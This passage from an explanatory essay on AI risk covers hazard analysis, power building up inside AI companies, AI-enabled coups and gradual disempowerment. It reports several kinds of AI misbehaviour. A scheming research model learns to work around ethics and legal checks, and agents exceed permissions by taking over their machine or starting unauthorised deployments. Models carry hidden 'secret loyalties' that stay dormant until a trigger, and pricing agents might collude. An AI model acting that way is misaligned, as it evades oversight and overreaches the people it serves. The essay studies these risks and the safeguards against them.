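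La Malfa and colleagues warn that these percentages describe only their collection and do not estimate how often such harms occur. Their categories still help to fill a gap, because none of the ten earlier classifications they examined, including TASRA, fully covered operational or strategic failures, such as those a firm might suffer from its own agents.

### Can analysts find an ability that nobody has imagined?

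They are unlikely to find it by listing scenarios, since a list contains only what its makers can think of. La Malfa and colleagues' collection has a category for geopolitical and security risks, but all of its entries came from real incidents and GPT-4o-mini generated none. Only eight of the 8,356 generated scenarios involved manipulative behaviour by an agent. The researchers wonder whether some new kinds of risk are harder to find with a language model, which may mostly repeat patterns from its training data.

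STPA partly avoids this problem, because an analyst can test a safeguard without predicting the new ability that will defeat it. At the insurer, it would have been enough to ask what would limit the agent if it stopped getting stuck, even if nobody foresaw the postcode job. The same check works for any safeguard that relies on a machine being slow, forgetful or unable to do something.

However, the analyst still depends on the diagram, which may omit links that arise when a familiar tool is used in an unforeseen way. A diagram of OpenAI's July test, for example, would probably have shown Artifactory as a source of software packages, with no line connecting one agent to another.

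Evidence that these methods reduce harm is harder to find than evidence that they help analysts. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, and recommended it as a complement to existing safety measures. Neither McLean and colleagues nor La Malfa and colleagues tested whether their results made anyone safer. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify risks, but their scheme's measured advantage was in ease of use, where it scored slightly higher than an earlier one (5.75 against 5.46 out of 7).

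A direct test would compare accidents at organisations that use a method with those at similar organisations that do not. Serious accidents are rare, so this could take years, and the models would change in the meantime. A quicker test would give analysts who have not heard how a known incident ended only the documents that existed before it, and see whether they find the weakness that caused it.

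Mylius also suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, which would save experts' time but create new risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a safety tool that uses a language model. The hazards it lists include a model call that nobody logs, rules that change between runs, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis.

### Estimating how likely and how bad

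STPA is a worst-case method, so it can leave an organisation with a long list of hazards and little idea of which to deal with first. Probabilistic risk assessment can help, because assessors estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers have used it since the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to calculate the chance that a sequence of failures will damage a reactor's core.

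Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the usual calculation does not work for AI. An engineer can estimate how often a power network will fail from the known failure rates of its generators and transformers. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody has listed. They therefore ask assessors to trace how a system's abilities could harm society, and to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact figures.

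Suppose the insurer's assessors expect a large pricing error once every one to ten years, at a cost of $100,000 to $1 million. They put the chance of the agent destroying the customer database at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion. Multiplying the low estimates together, and then the high estimates, gives an expected loss of $10,000 to $1 million a year for each risk. The unlikely disaster therefore deserves at least as much attention as the routine error, and probably more, since it could bankrupt the firm. If the new model makes the disaster ten times as likely, its expected loss rises to between $100,000 and $10 million a year, and it becomes the clear priority.

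The top of each range is a hundred times the bottom, so these figures support only rough comparisons. They may also be too low. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks an ability. They also recommend leaving an ample margin, because the calculation omits any hazard that nobody has thought of.

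Their framework also requires assessors to write down the assumptions behind each estimate, which may be as useful as the estimates. The insurer's January assessment would have had to state that the agent gets stuck after about ten changes. If somebody had been responsible for rereading the assessment whenever the supplier changed the model, that person would have known in June which assumption to test first.

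## Power built up inside AI companies

The insurer's supervisor did not know what her new agent could do, but its supplier could have told her. When an AI company uses a model it has not released, outsiders may not even know the model exists. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) ask what could go wrong then. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for signs of deception. As of April 2025, they found almost no rules or plans for such use.

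### Why the strongest models stay inside first

Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that develops it, where staff may use it for real work as well as testing. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its Voice Engine more than a year before the public could use it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

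Stix and colleagues give two reasons why these periods might get longer. First, AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company than customers would pay for it. Second, selling a model lets rivals use it, and if the first company to build a far more capable system takes most of the profit, a company does better to keep its best tools to itself.

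By late 2026, AI companies were withholding only some of their powerful models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both for safety reasons, but the two companies went on releasing other powerful models because they needed the income. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion, which would be hard to justify to investors if it stopped selling its models. Complete secrecy therefore seems unlikely for now, but even a delay in sharing its work would let a company get ahead of what outsiders know.

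The internal version of a model may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model may also have access to the company's code, its computing resources and the training of its successors. A company may give the model to all its staff, selected teams or a few leaders. When fewer people have access, fewer can notice misuse.

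Stix and colleagues had little evidence of what companies allowed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on access to models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that internal agents could plausibly have started small deployments of their own without permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

### Research that outruns its supervisors

In the first of Stix and colleagues' two scenarios, people lose control of an AI system that does AI research. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing. Suppose a new model raises this to nine times a year. If efficiency starts at 1, then after t years it is:

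- at the old pace, 3^t
- at the new pace, 9^t, which equals 3^(2t)

The company now makes a year's progress in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but measured by the time taken, the rate has doubled. Going three times as fast would mean a 27-fold gain each year. The scenario therefore assumes roughly the speed-up that METR has since estimated at Anthropic, although METR measured benchmark performance, not algorithmic efficiency.

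At that pace, staff have less time to examine each model before it starts work on the next. They might miss a model that is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In one example, a company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model makes training much cheaper, so the developers trust it with more resources and larger projects. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down. Whenever it works around one of these and succeeds, training reinforces the habit. Eventually, it seeks resources and freedom from interference whatever the task.

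Nobody has observed this whole sequence. When Stix and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had seen some incompetent scheming in controlled experiments. The reward step now has better evidence behind it, because OpenAI found that it had rewarded an agent for taking over its own machine to finish an impossible exercise.

### A company that outgrows its checks

Stix and colleagues' other scenario does not need a disobedient machine. The AI does what its users want, and the danger comes from how much those users can then do:

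1. A company puts its best model to work on AI research, and each improved model speeds up the next.
2. Most of the improvement comes from better software. The company doesn't have to build data centres or buy chips on a scale that outsiders would notice.
3. It keeps the newest models to itself, so anyone who judges by its public products underestimates it.
4. It runs a great many copies as a workforce, which can work without breaks and take on projects in almost any industry.
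5. The usual checks on a large company weaken. Regulators take longer to investigate a decision than the company takes to make the next one, and a strike has little effect on a firm that needs few workers.
6. The company acquires abilities that used to belong to states, such as large-scale intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the elections and constitutions that restrain a government.

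Anthropic's unreleased models and their unplanned skill at attacking software support parts of the argument that power can build up inside AI companies. It is much less certain that better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

The fourth step seems the weakest. A workforce of copies could quickly compete with law firms or software houses, but a company that wants to make medicines or aircraft also needs factories, permits and customers who trust it. A company could become very powerful without being able to enter "almost any industry", and its rivals in industries that take longer to enter would have time to object.

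Power can build up inside an AI company whether or not anyone is trying to take it. In the unplanned version, a government uses the company's models for important work because they are the best available. Officials ask the models for advice, agencies stop maintaining their own expertise, and eventually the government cannot easily refuse the company anything. In the planned version, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and use it to pursue their own aims. Stix and colleagues note that the planned version can grow out of something like the unplanned one, when a project with harmless aims slowly expands.

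When an AI company gains power without anyone planning it, the power is unexpected for everyone involved. A planned seizure of power doesn't surprise the plotters, but it does surprise the board and the rest of the staff, who are also responsible for what the company does. Honest managers could do much to prevent an unplanned gain in power by measuring their company's influence and publishing the results. This would not prevent a planned seizure, because the plotters would falsify the measurements.

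### Coups without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, analysed planned seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to overthrow a government today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, work slowly or warn a journalist. Their ability to do so is an unplanned safeguard against coups, and a leader who replaces these people with AI removes it.

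Suppose a plot fails if even one participant refuses, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. With 100 participants, the chance that nobody refuses is below 1%. With five participants and AI systems doing the rest of the work, the chance is 77%. These figures are invented, and real people influence each other, so a hundred officers may all obey or all mutiny. Even so, reducing the number of people who must agree makes a plot much more likely to survive its early stages.

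Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state might, for example, replace officers with military AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody trains a model to serve a particular person's interests while it appears to serve its users. If that model helps to train later ones, it may pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the use of AI that is much better at strategy, weapons design or hacking than anything their opponents have.

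A secret loyalty would be especially useful to the head of an AI company, who could sell the model to a government and exploit the loyalty later. The buyer might test the model thoroughly and find nothing, because it could behave perfectly until a particular moment. Today many engineers work on each major release, and some of them might notice a suspicious change to the training data. If AI agents did most of that work and reported to one person, planting a secret loyalty would be far easier.

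Stix and colleagues draw on this analysis for several ways a group could use a lead in AI to take control of a state. The group could give illegal orders to systems that obey them, hack automated weapons, develop new weapons secretly, or disable a country's defences before anyone can organise resistance. Most of these methods depend on how far armies and ministries have already automated. For example, taking over a fleet of drones is decisive only if drones do most of the fighting.

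Davidson and colleagues propose that developers include rules against helping with coups in the instructions their models learn to follow, and test whether the models obey them. They also want independent teams to check models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and strong security to prevent tampering with the models. Companies would share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies to prevent exclusive access. Armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup.

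The first of these proposals tries to restore the ability to refuse by giving it to the machine that replaces the officer or engineer. This is a good idea for models a company sells, but it offers less protection inside the company, where some staff can use helpful-only versions that refuse nothing and whoever controls training can remove the rule. The proposals for audits and shared access do not depend on the model's good behaviour, so they offer better protection against the company's own leaders.

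### Could it happen although almost nobody wants it?

Rose Hadshar, one of the three, has since turned her attention to extreme power concentration, in which a small elite gains practical control over the world's main political and economic decisions. In an interview with Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she argued that this could happen without a coup. She mainly imagines companies and governments using the equivalent of tens of millions of tireless workers to analyse events more deeply than others can, make clever deals and turn public opinion against opponents, rather than robot armies. Within these organisations, loyal AI systems replace staff, and control passes to fewer and fewer people. Her account overlaps with the gradual loss of human influence, except that in hers a small group gains the influence that everyone else loses.

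AI also makes it easier to turn money into work. Today, a billionaire who wants to get more done must find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient when they grow too large. Someone with enough computing power could instead run more copies of an AI, and their work would earn money to pay for even more copies.

The main objection is that nearly everyone would lose, including most of today's rich and the staff of every AI company that falls behind, so they have strong reasons to work together to stop it. Hadshar accepts that this is a strong objection but answers that they might fail to coordinate. Courts and parliaments developed over centuries to deal with people working at human speed. The public may not notice the change or may be busy with a war or mass unemployment, and some of those who could resist would be getting richer. Elections might continue while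 a few companies influence who can stand and what voters hear.

How convincing this argument is depends mostly on how quickly power builds up. In 2026 outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack, the accelerating research at Anthropic and the unreleased models that worried staff, though sometimes months late. A delay of a few months would not matter much if power took ten years to build up, but it could be decisive if that took only one. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at its level of late 2025, because the argument depends on machines eventually being able to do most or all human work.

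She is unsure which measures should come first. Audits for secret loyalties are useful, but stopping one kind of plotter may only improve another's chances. If auditors stop every company executive from planting a secret loyalty in an AI system, a president who openly demands loyal systems faces fewer competitors. She therefore leans towards measures that help in many situations, such as good AI fact-checking for the public and access to the best models for legislators, judges and investigative journalists.

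### Personal agents as gatekeepers

A company can also become powerful through what it sells. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Max von Thun, director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, makes this case about personal AI agents, which buy things, send emails and book tables for their users. He writes that people can easily switch between chatbots, but that an agent is much harder to leave once it has learned a person's preferences and is connected to her bank, calendar and email.

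The largest companies can also bring agents to people who never looked for them. Google bundles Gemini with its search engine and Android, Meta bundles Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. According to von Thun, they are also restricting rivals' access to these platforms.

A dominant agent would stand between buyers and sellers. As an invented example, if one agent handled $20,000 of purchases a year for each of 100 million users and its maker charged sellers 2%, the maker would collect $40 billion a year. A seller who refused to pay would disappear from the agent's recommendations, and most users would never know. The maker could also collect data on both sides of every sale, or steer users towards whatever earns the maker most. Agents from different makers might learn to collude, like the pricing programs at the German petrol stations.

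An ordinary model with access to millions of accounts is enough to give a company this kind of power, even without secrecy. The makers intend part of the result, since they want customers to stay, but a company that set out only to sell more subscriptions could end up deciding which newspapers people read.

Von Thun concedes that the market is still competitive and that many of these harms are only beginning. That weakens any claim that monopoly is inevitable, but it also means that remedies would be easy to introduce now. He suggests stopping large firms from favouring their own agents, requiring agents to work with competing services so that people can switch, banning invasive surveillance, and obliging agents to act in their users' interest. This last duty would be hard to enforce, since users can rarely tell whether an agent found the best offer for them or the most profitable one for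 the firm.

### Four things that might limit a company

Rivals are the most obvious limit on an AI company's power. If two companies improve at the same pace, neither pulls ahead. But if only one doubles its pace, it makes two years' progress in the first year, and the other needs another year to reach the same point. After two years the gap is two years. This assumes that the leader can keep up its pace, and it ignores leaks and staff who change employers, both of which help the slower company. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the most advanced work and that others will struggle to catch up. Two companies can check each other, but they are a weak safeguard for everybody else, particularly if they have reasons to cooperate.

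Open models give outsiders another source of AI capability, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its servers. But they trail companies' internal models by more than the few months often quoted, which is the gap to the best public models. If an open model is six months behind the public ones, and the company uses its models for four months before release, the open model is ten months behind the internal ones. If the company's research has also doubled in speed, those ten months contain as much progress as twenty did before. (These figures are also invented.) A copy of a model is also of limited use to someone without the computing power to run it a million times.

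Governments can demand documents, arrest executives or occupy a data centre, and no AI company has an army. As long as soldiers and police obey it, a government can stop an AI company if it knows the company is dangerous and wants to stop it. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected slowing AI down, on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". A government may also prefer to use a company's power rather than limit it. A president could more easily take over an AI company with few human staff, because he would not need thousands of engineers to keep working for him. State authority is therefore a poor protection against the concentration of power in general, even though it is a good one against a company.

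For that reason, Hadshar is sceptical of putting all advanced AI development into one national or international project. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer something closer to Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. Under this arrangement, an international body would give contracts to several competing developers.

AI companies buy advanced chips from very few suppliers and need enormous amounts of electricity, so a supplier or a government could stop them from growing, but they could still use the chips they already have. If better software cut the computing that each copy of a model needs to a third, chips that could run a million copies could then run three million. Cutting off the electricity would work faster, unless the company had its own power station. Stix and colleagues suggest a more practical way to use this dependence, which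 is for the government to offer energy and better security in return for information about internal models.

The threat of using force or cutting off a company's electricity helps only if somebody outside the company knows when to act. Rivals and governments could both respond earlier if they had reliable information, so disclosure rules for companies matter a great deal.

### What the law requires

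Laws on "deploying" AI can cover a company's internal use of it. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that many define the word more broadly than releasing a product, which is how most people would understand it. Three bills in the US Senate counted a company that uses an AI system internally, or for itself, as a deployer. Colorado's AI Act defines "deploy" as using a high-risk system, and a Texas bill defined it as "put into effect or commercialize".

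Many of these texts were only proposals, including a 2024 Illinois bill with a similarly broad definition, and Virginia's governor vetoed another. Even a law that covers a developer may achieve little if it addresses a different problem. Stix and colleagues give an example from a Washington State bill. It would have required a developer that used AI to allocate tasks among its engineers to make sure the system did not discriminate, but the developer could have built a secret cyberweapon without breaking that rule.

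Under the European Union's AI Act, a company "puts a system into service" when it supplies the system for its own use. Stix and colleagues read this as including internal deployment. Their reading is reasonable, but the definition refers to own use "in the Union", and the leading American companies do most of their research in the United States. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can therefore require a good deal of information about models that companies sell in Europe, but its authority over a model kept in California is much less clear.

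California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, deals directly with companies' internal use of their models. It makes the largest developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from this use. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them. Developers don't need permission under the Act to start using a model. The Act defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage through, for example, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so a company wouldn't have to report that it had gradually become indispensable to a government.

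New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary Mondaq published in April 2026. WXXI News reported that companies had to register from November. It is too early to tell how the state will enforce the law.

Other dangerous industries face stricter rules before they sell anything. An American company that wants to test a new pesticide in the field normally needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, which can refuse if the safety data are inadequate. A company that wants to try a new chemical on a small market must say how much it will use and how many people will be exposed. Stix and colleagues suggest, based on these rules, that an AI company should decide in advance who may use a new model and for what.

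They recommend that companies test a model for scheming before staff start using it, and apply safeguards chosen in advance if the results reach certain thresholds. An internal team would run the tests and report to a more independent board, which would decide whether the model could be used and under what conditions. Companies would give selected outsiders, including government agencies, a description of each internal model, its test results and the rules for its use. They would also prepare emergency plans with governments.

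This arrangement is sensible for a scheming model but less reliable against a scheming executive, because the company itself would appoint the board. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that others may dismiss a board or overrule it, as happened at OpenAI. They consider filling the board with government officials once models become powerful enough. Protection against the company's leaders therefore comes mainly from telling outsiders, whom the leaders cannot dismiss but who have to trust the description they receive.

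### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He had changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that even an extra year or two to improve safety would greatly reduce the risk.

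His plan has three parts. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help where competition law prevented this. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while still restricting China's access to advanced chips.

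Leaders of several rival companies supported him, but they did not all mean the same thing. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version might prevent misuse by customers, but it would also widen the gap between what companies have and what outsiders can see.

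Karpf agrees that commercial races are dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. Whatever Amodei's motives, an agreement on pace among the leading companies could protect their position, and it would give a handful of executives more influence over a technology that affects everybody. This is a strong objection to coordination among companies without public control. It applies much less to the evaluators, because they reduce a company's information advantage.

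Amodei has partly answered this concern by asking for laws. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes the principles as five elements that any effective law should contain at minimum, and notes that Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

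Anthropic has gone furthest in giving independent evaluators access. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish, though it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

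So far only METR has this level of access. Other evaluators have less, and those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* names the consultancy Accenture, the AI company Faculty and Hugging Face among the others Anthropic has approached.

OpenAI acted later than Anthropic and promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord made in September in which six companies, including Google, Meta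 and xAI, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that pledge while showing its evaluators much less than Anthropic shows METR.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the level of access given to outside evaluators matters. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal models or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo has an interest here, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator and soon did. Its point about timing is still correct, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of that attack.

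According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), embedded evaluation may achieve little, even with access, if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on company decisions. Apollo Research wants developers to make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or disprove and report on publicly. But these principles concern models that scheme. To guard against people seizing power, an evaluator would also have to see who uses the strongest internal models and what they ask for, even when the user is the chief executive.

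## Two society-wide analyses: gaining power too fast and losing it gradually

An evaluator working inside Anthropic can learn a lot about that company, but some dangers extend beyond any one company. In "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists", the independent researcher Alex Flint argues that humanity may gain power faster than it can learn to use it safely. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people may slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. Both arguments could be right, and both start from the observation that powerful institutions have always needed people to function and may soon need them much less.

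### Flint's argument, premise by premise

Flint tries to use only premises that nearly everyone could accept. Flint does not assume that AI will have goals, that one system will dominate or that progress will be sudden, and the argument would apply equally to software copies of human minds.

1. Every powerful system so far has used people as essential parts.
2. AI may make it possible to build powerful systems that do not.
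3. People tend to build and use such systems once they can, and they will be able to improve every part of them by trial and error.
4. People will therefore gain power quickly, over years or decades.
5. Past gains in human power have raised existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.
6. By default, a rapid gain will raise it again.

Flint calls a system powerful if a small change in its design can have a much larger effect on the future of life on Earth. Such a system stops without the people inside it, though they don't necessarily control it. A court, for example, needs its staff to serve summonses, but a clerk can't redirect it. Google's search engine answers a single query without human help, but people have to maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The Mars rover Curiosity does a few things on its own, but it influences the future only through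 the people who study its data.

The third premise matters because engineers have improved aircraft, cookware and phones by tinkering, but nobody could tinker with human minds in the same way. Every powerful institution has therefore contained a part that hardly changes. Education does improve people, and a court works better with well-educated clerks, but each clerk has to learn from the beginning and nobody can copy a good judge. So the premise holds in a weaker form, which is that AI would be much easier to improve than people are.

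Flint leaves open how long people will keep the power they gain. They might hold it for good, for decades, or for minutes before a self-improving system takes it from them. In each case there is a period in which people become much more powerful.

### One or two cases are not a trend

A commenter on the essay disputed the fifth premise, arguing that only nuclear and biological weapons might have raised existential risk so far, and doubting that nuclear weapons could end humanity. The danger from these weapons did not obviously come from how fast people developed them. The commenter also argued that most other inventions lower the risk slightly, because they give people more ways to survive a disaster such as a meteor impact.

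Flint replied that danger arises when people who cannot coordinate hold risky technologies, and that earlier discoveries leading to those technologies also raise the risk. The commenter found this circular, arguing that Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century research may have helped make AI possible, but it raised existential risk only if AI is dangerous, so it can't be evidence that AI is dangerous. Flint answered that no existential catastrophe has ever happened, so we can only estimate such a risk by reasoning about the future.

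The commenter is right about the trend, because one or two cases from the past century cannot show what usually follows a gain in power. Flint's answer is a fair defence of forecasting, but a forecast would have to rest on what AI could do rather than on the historical premise.

A better version of the argument would rely on speed. Suppose, using invented figures, that laws and safety habits always suit the technology of ten years ago. If technology becomes 3% more powerful each year, people have about 1.3 times the power that their laws were made for; at 30% a year, they have about 14 times. This version doesn't depend on a long record of near-disasters, but it does assume that institutions can't speed up too, and AI might help them do so.

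Flint also argues that nobody has chosen how fast AI should spread. Companies introduce it about as fast as is profitable, which would be the wisest pace only by remarkable coincidence. By 2026 there were exceptions, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and OpenAI's training pauses. But these were individual companies' responses to particular dangers, and Flint had already acknowledged that a slower pace could result from haphazard rules instead of a considered choice.

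The essay's last step is its weakest. Flint argues that people can almost certainly do something useful, because denying this would mean ruling out every possible action. That is true, but many possible actions would make matters worse, and the argument gives no way to tell which ones would help.

Flint gives a good reason to pay attention to AI but doesn't show how large the risk is. Flint also treats humanity as one party that gains power. In practice, some people would gain it first, and they might use it against the rest, as in an AI-enabled coup.

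### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to people once institutions no longer need them. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They argue that present-day economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned, though nothing guarantees this. These systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been present in every society so far.

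| | How people steer it on purpose | Why it has had to serve them anyway | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Purchases, boycotts, strikes | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell | AI does the work and chooses suppliers and investments |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their communities tend to die out | AI writes, selects and passes on ideas |
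| State | Elections, protest | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | AI profits pay the taxes, and machines do the policing and paperwork |

If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also be more effective than people at pursuing harmful incentives that already exist, such as the profit in addictive products. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually and permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and that this could lead to human extinction. This could happen even if no AI system disobeys anyone or suddenly becomes much more capable.

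In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy things mainly because they can do useful work. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. Young people may stop training for a job even before a machine can do it, which makes it more likely that a machine will take it over.

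The early stages might look like good news. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. The economy could keep growing throughout. People might remain comfortable while losing their say in what it produces or, in the worst case, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy.

The paper gives a small, real example for culture. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. They posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Sydney did little harm. A few lines of instructions can make unrelated models, including one of Meta's, behave in much the same way. The pattern began in one machine and spread partly because other machines could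 easily reproduce it. But people still did much of the spreading, so the example only hints at a culture that could continue without them.

Nobody runs an economy the way managers run a firm, so it is nobody's job to notice this. Each manager intends to cut costs, and each minister intends to improve a service. The need for human labour limits them, but nobody designed it as a safeguard, just as the purchasing firm didn't design the length of its working day as one.

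### A state that no longer needs wage taxes

The historian Charles Tilly argued that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they relied on them for taxes, labour and military service. Rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens. They can use this income to keep the army and the elite loyal, and people who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics.

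AI could put an ordinary state in a similar position. The table below, with invented figures, shows a government's revenue before and after AI takes over most work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and workers' spending | $70 billion | $15 billion |
| Taxes on company profits | $30 billion | $135 billion |
| Revenue lost if those wages and that spending fall by a tenth | 7% | 1% |
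| Revenue lost if a tenth of profits move abroad | 3% | 9% |

The government is richer, but it now has more to fear from companies than from its workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe several links that would turn this into a loop:

1. Firms replace workers with AI, so wages shrink and profits grow.
2. The government taxes the profits and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs.
3. Those people now depend on the government, while it depends less on them.
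4. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
5. The government passes laws that make further automation easier, and more workers lose their jobs.

The second step is also the obvious remedy for unemployment. This is the most valuable part of the analysis because it shows how a sensible solution to one problem can create another. Redistribution keeps people fed, but they then depend on the government remaining accountable just when it has less reason to be. A state that protected its citizens from harmful AI content could create the same problem, since it would gain control over what they read.

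The link from lost taxes to lost representation is less certain than the others. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil and still taxes wages. So work is not citizens' only source of influence. But an election binds a government only while officials and soldiers uphold the result. If AI replaced those officials and soldiers, as in the coup scenarios, pensioners' votes might count for less too. The loss of workers' taxes is therefore most dangerous when security forces are also automated.

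### Could owners and voters stay in charge?

If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, humanity would seem unlikely to lose control. People would own the machines and elect the governments that regulate them, so if the results were bad, owners could give different orders and voters could choose different leaders.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that each AI system can follow its instructions while society as a whole moves in a direction nobody chose. An owner may prefer to have a person approve every decision, but if that makes her firm slower than its rivals, she must drop the approvals or lose the business. Some AI systems might even effectively own themselves. Voters face a different problem, because they may rely on AI for news and their representatives may rely on it to draft laws.

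They also cite Millidge's argument that ownership does not preserve power when an economy changes quickly. English aristocrats owned most of the land, but they lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution. If landowners hold 90% of a country's wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while all other wealth grows by 30%, they hold less than half after ten years. The aristocrats could have avoided this by investing in factories. Because they lost power to other people, their case shows only that one group of owners can lose its position, not that humanity can.

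*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how voters might gradually lose power. Policy myopia means attending to visible but minor problems while neglecting serious ones that few people notice. The usual remedy is to direct officials' attention better, but the paper argues that institutions come to treat human judgement as slow and expensive, and remove it. People keep their votes and formal authority, but the real decisions happen elsewhere. This is plausible for routine decisions, such as benefit claims. The stronger claim, that policy myopia is the main cause of gradual disempowerment, would need evidence that it matters more than competition between firms or states.

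The reply about owners and voters is convincing wherever people can act together. One firm may be unable to afford human approval, but a law could require it of all firms. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such laws and taxes on AI revenue would help, but they expect them mostly to delay the process, because countries that give up the economic benefits may fall behind those that don't. They say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. The disagreement is about whether countries can coordinate. They have sometimes done so, as with the treaties on nuclear weapons, though never over something so useful to every business.

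### AI as a normal technology

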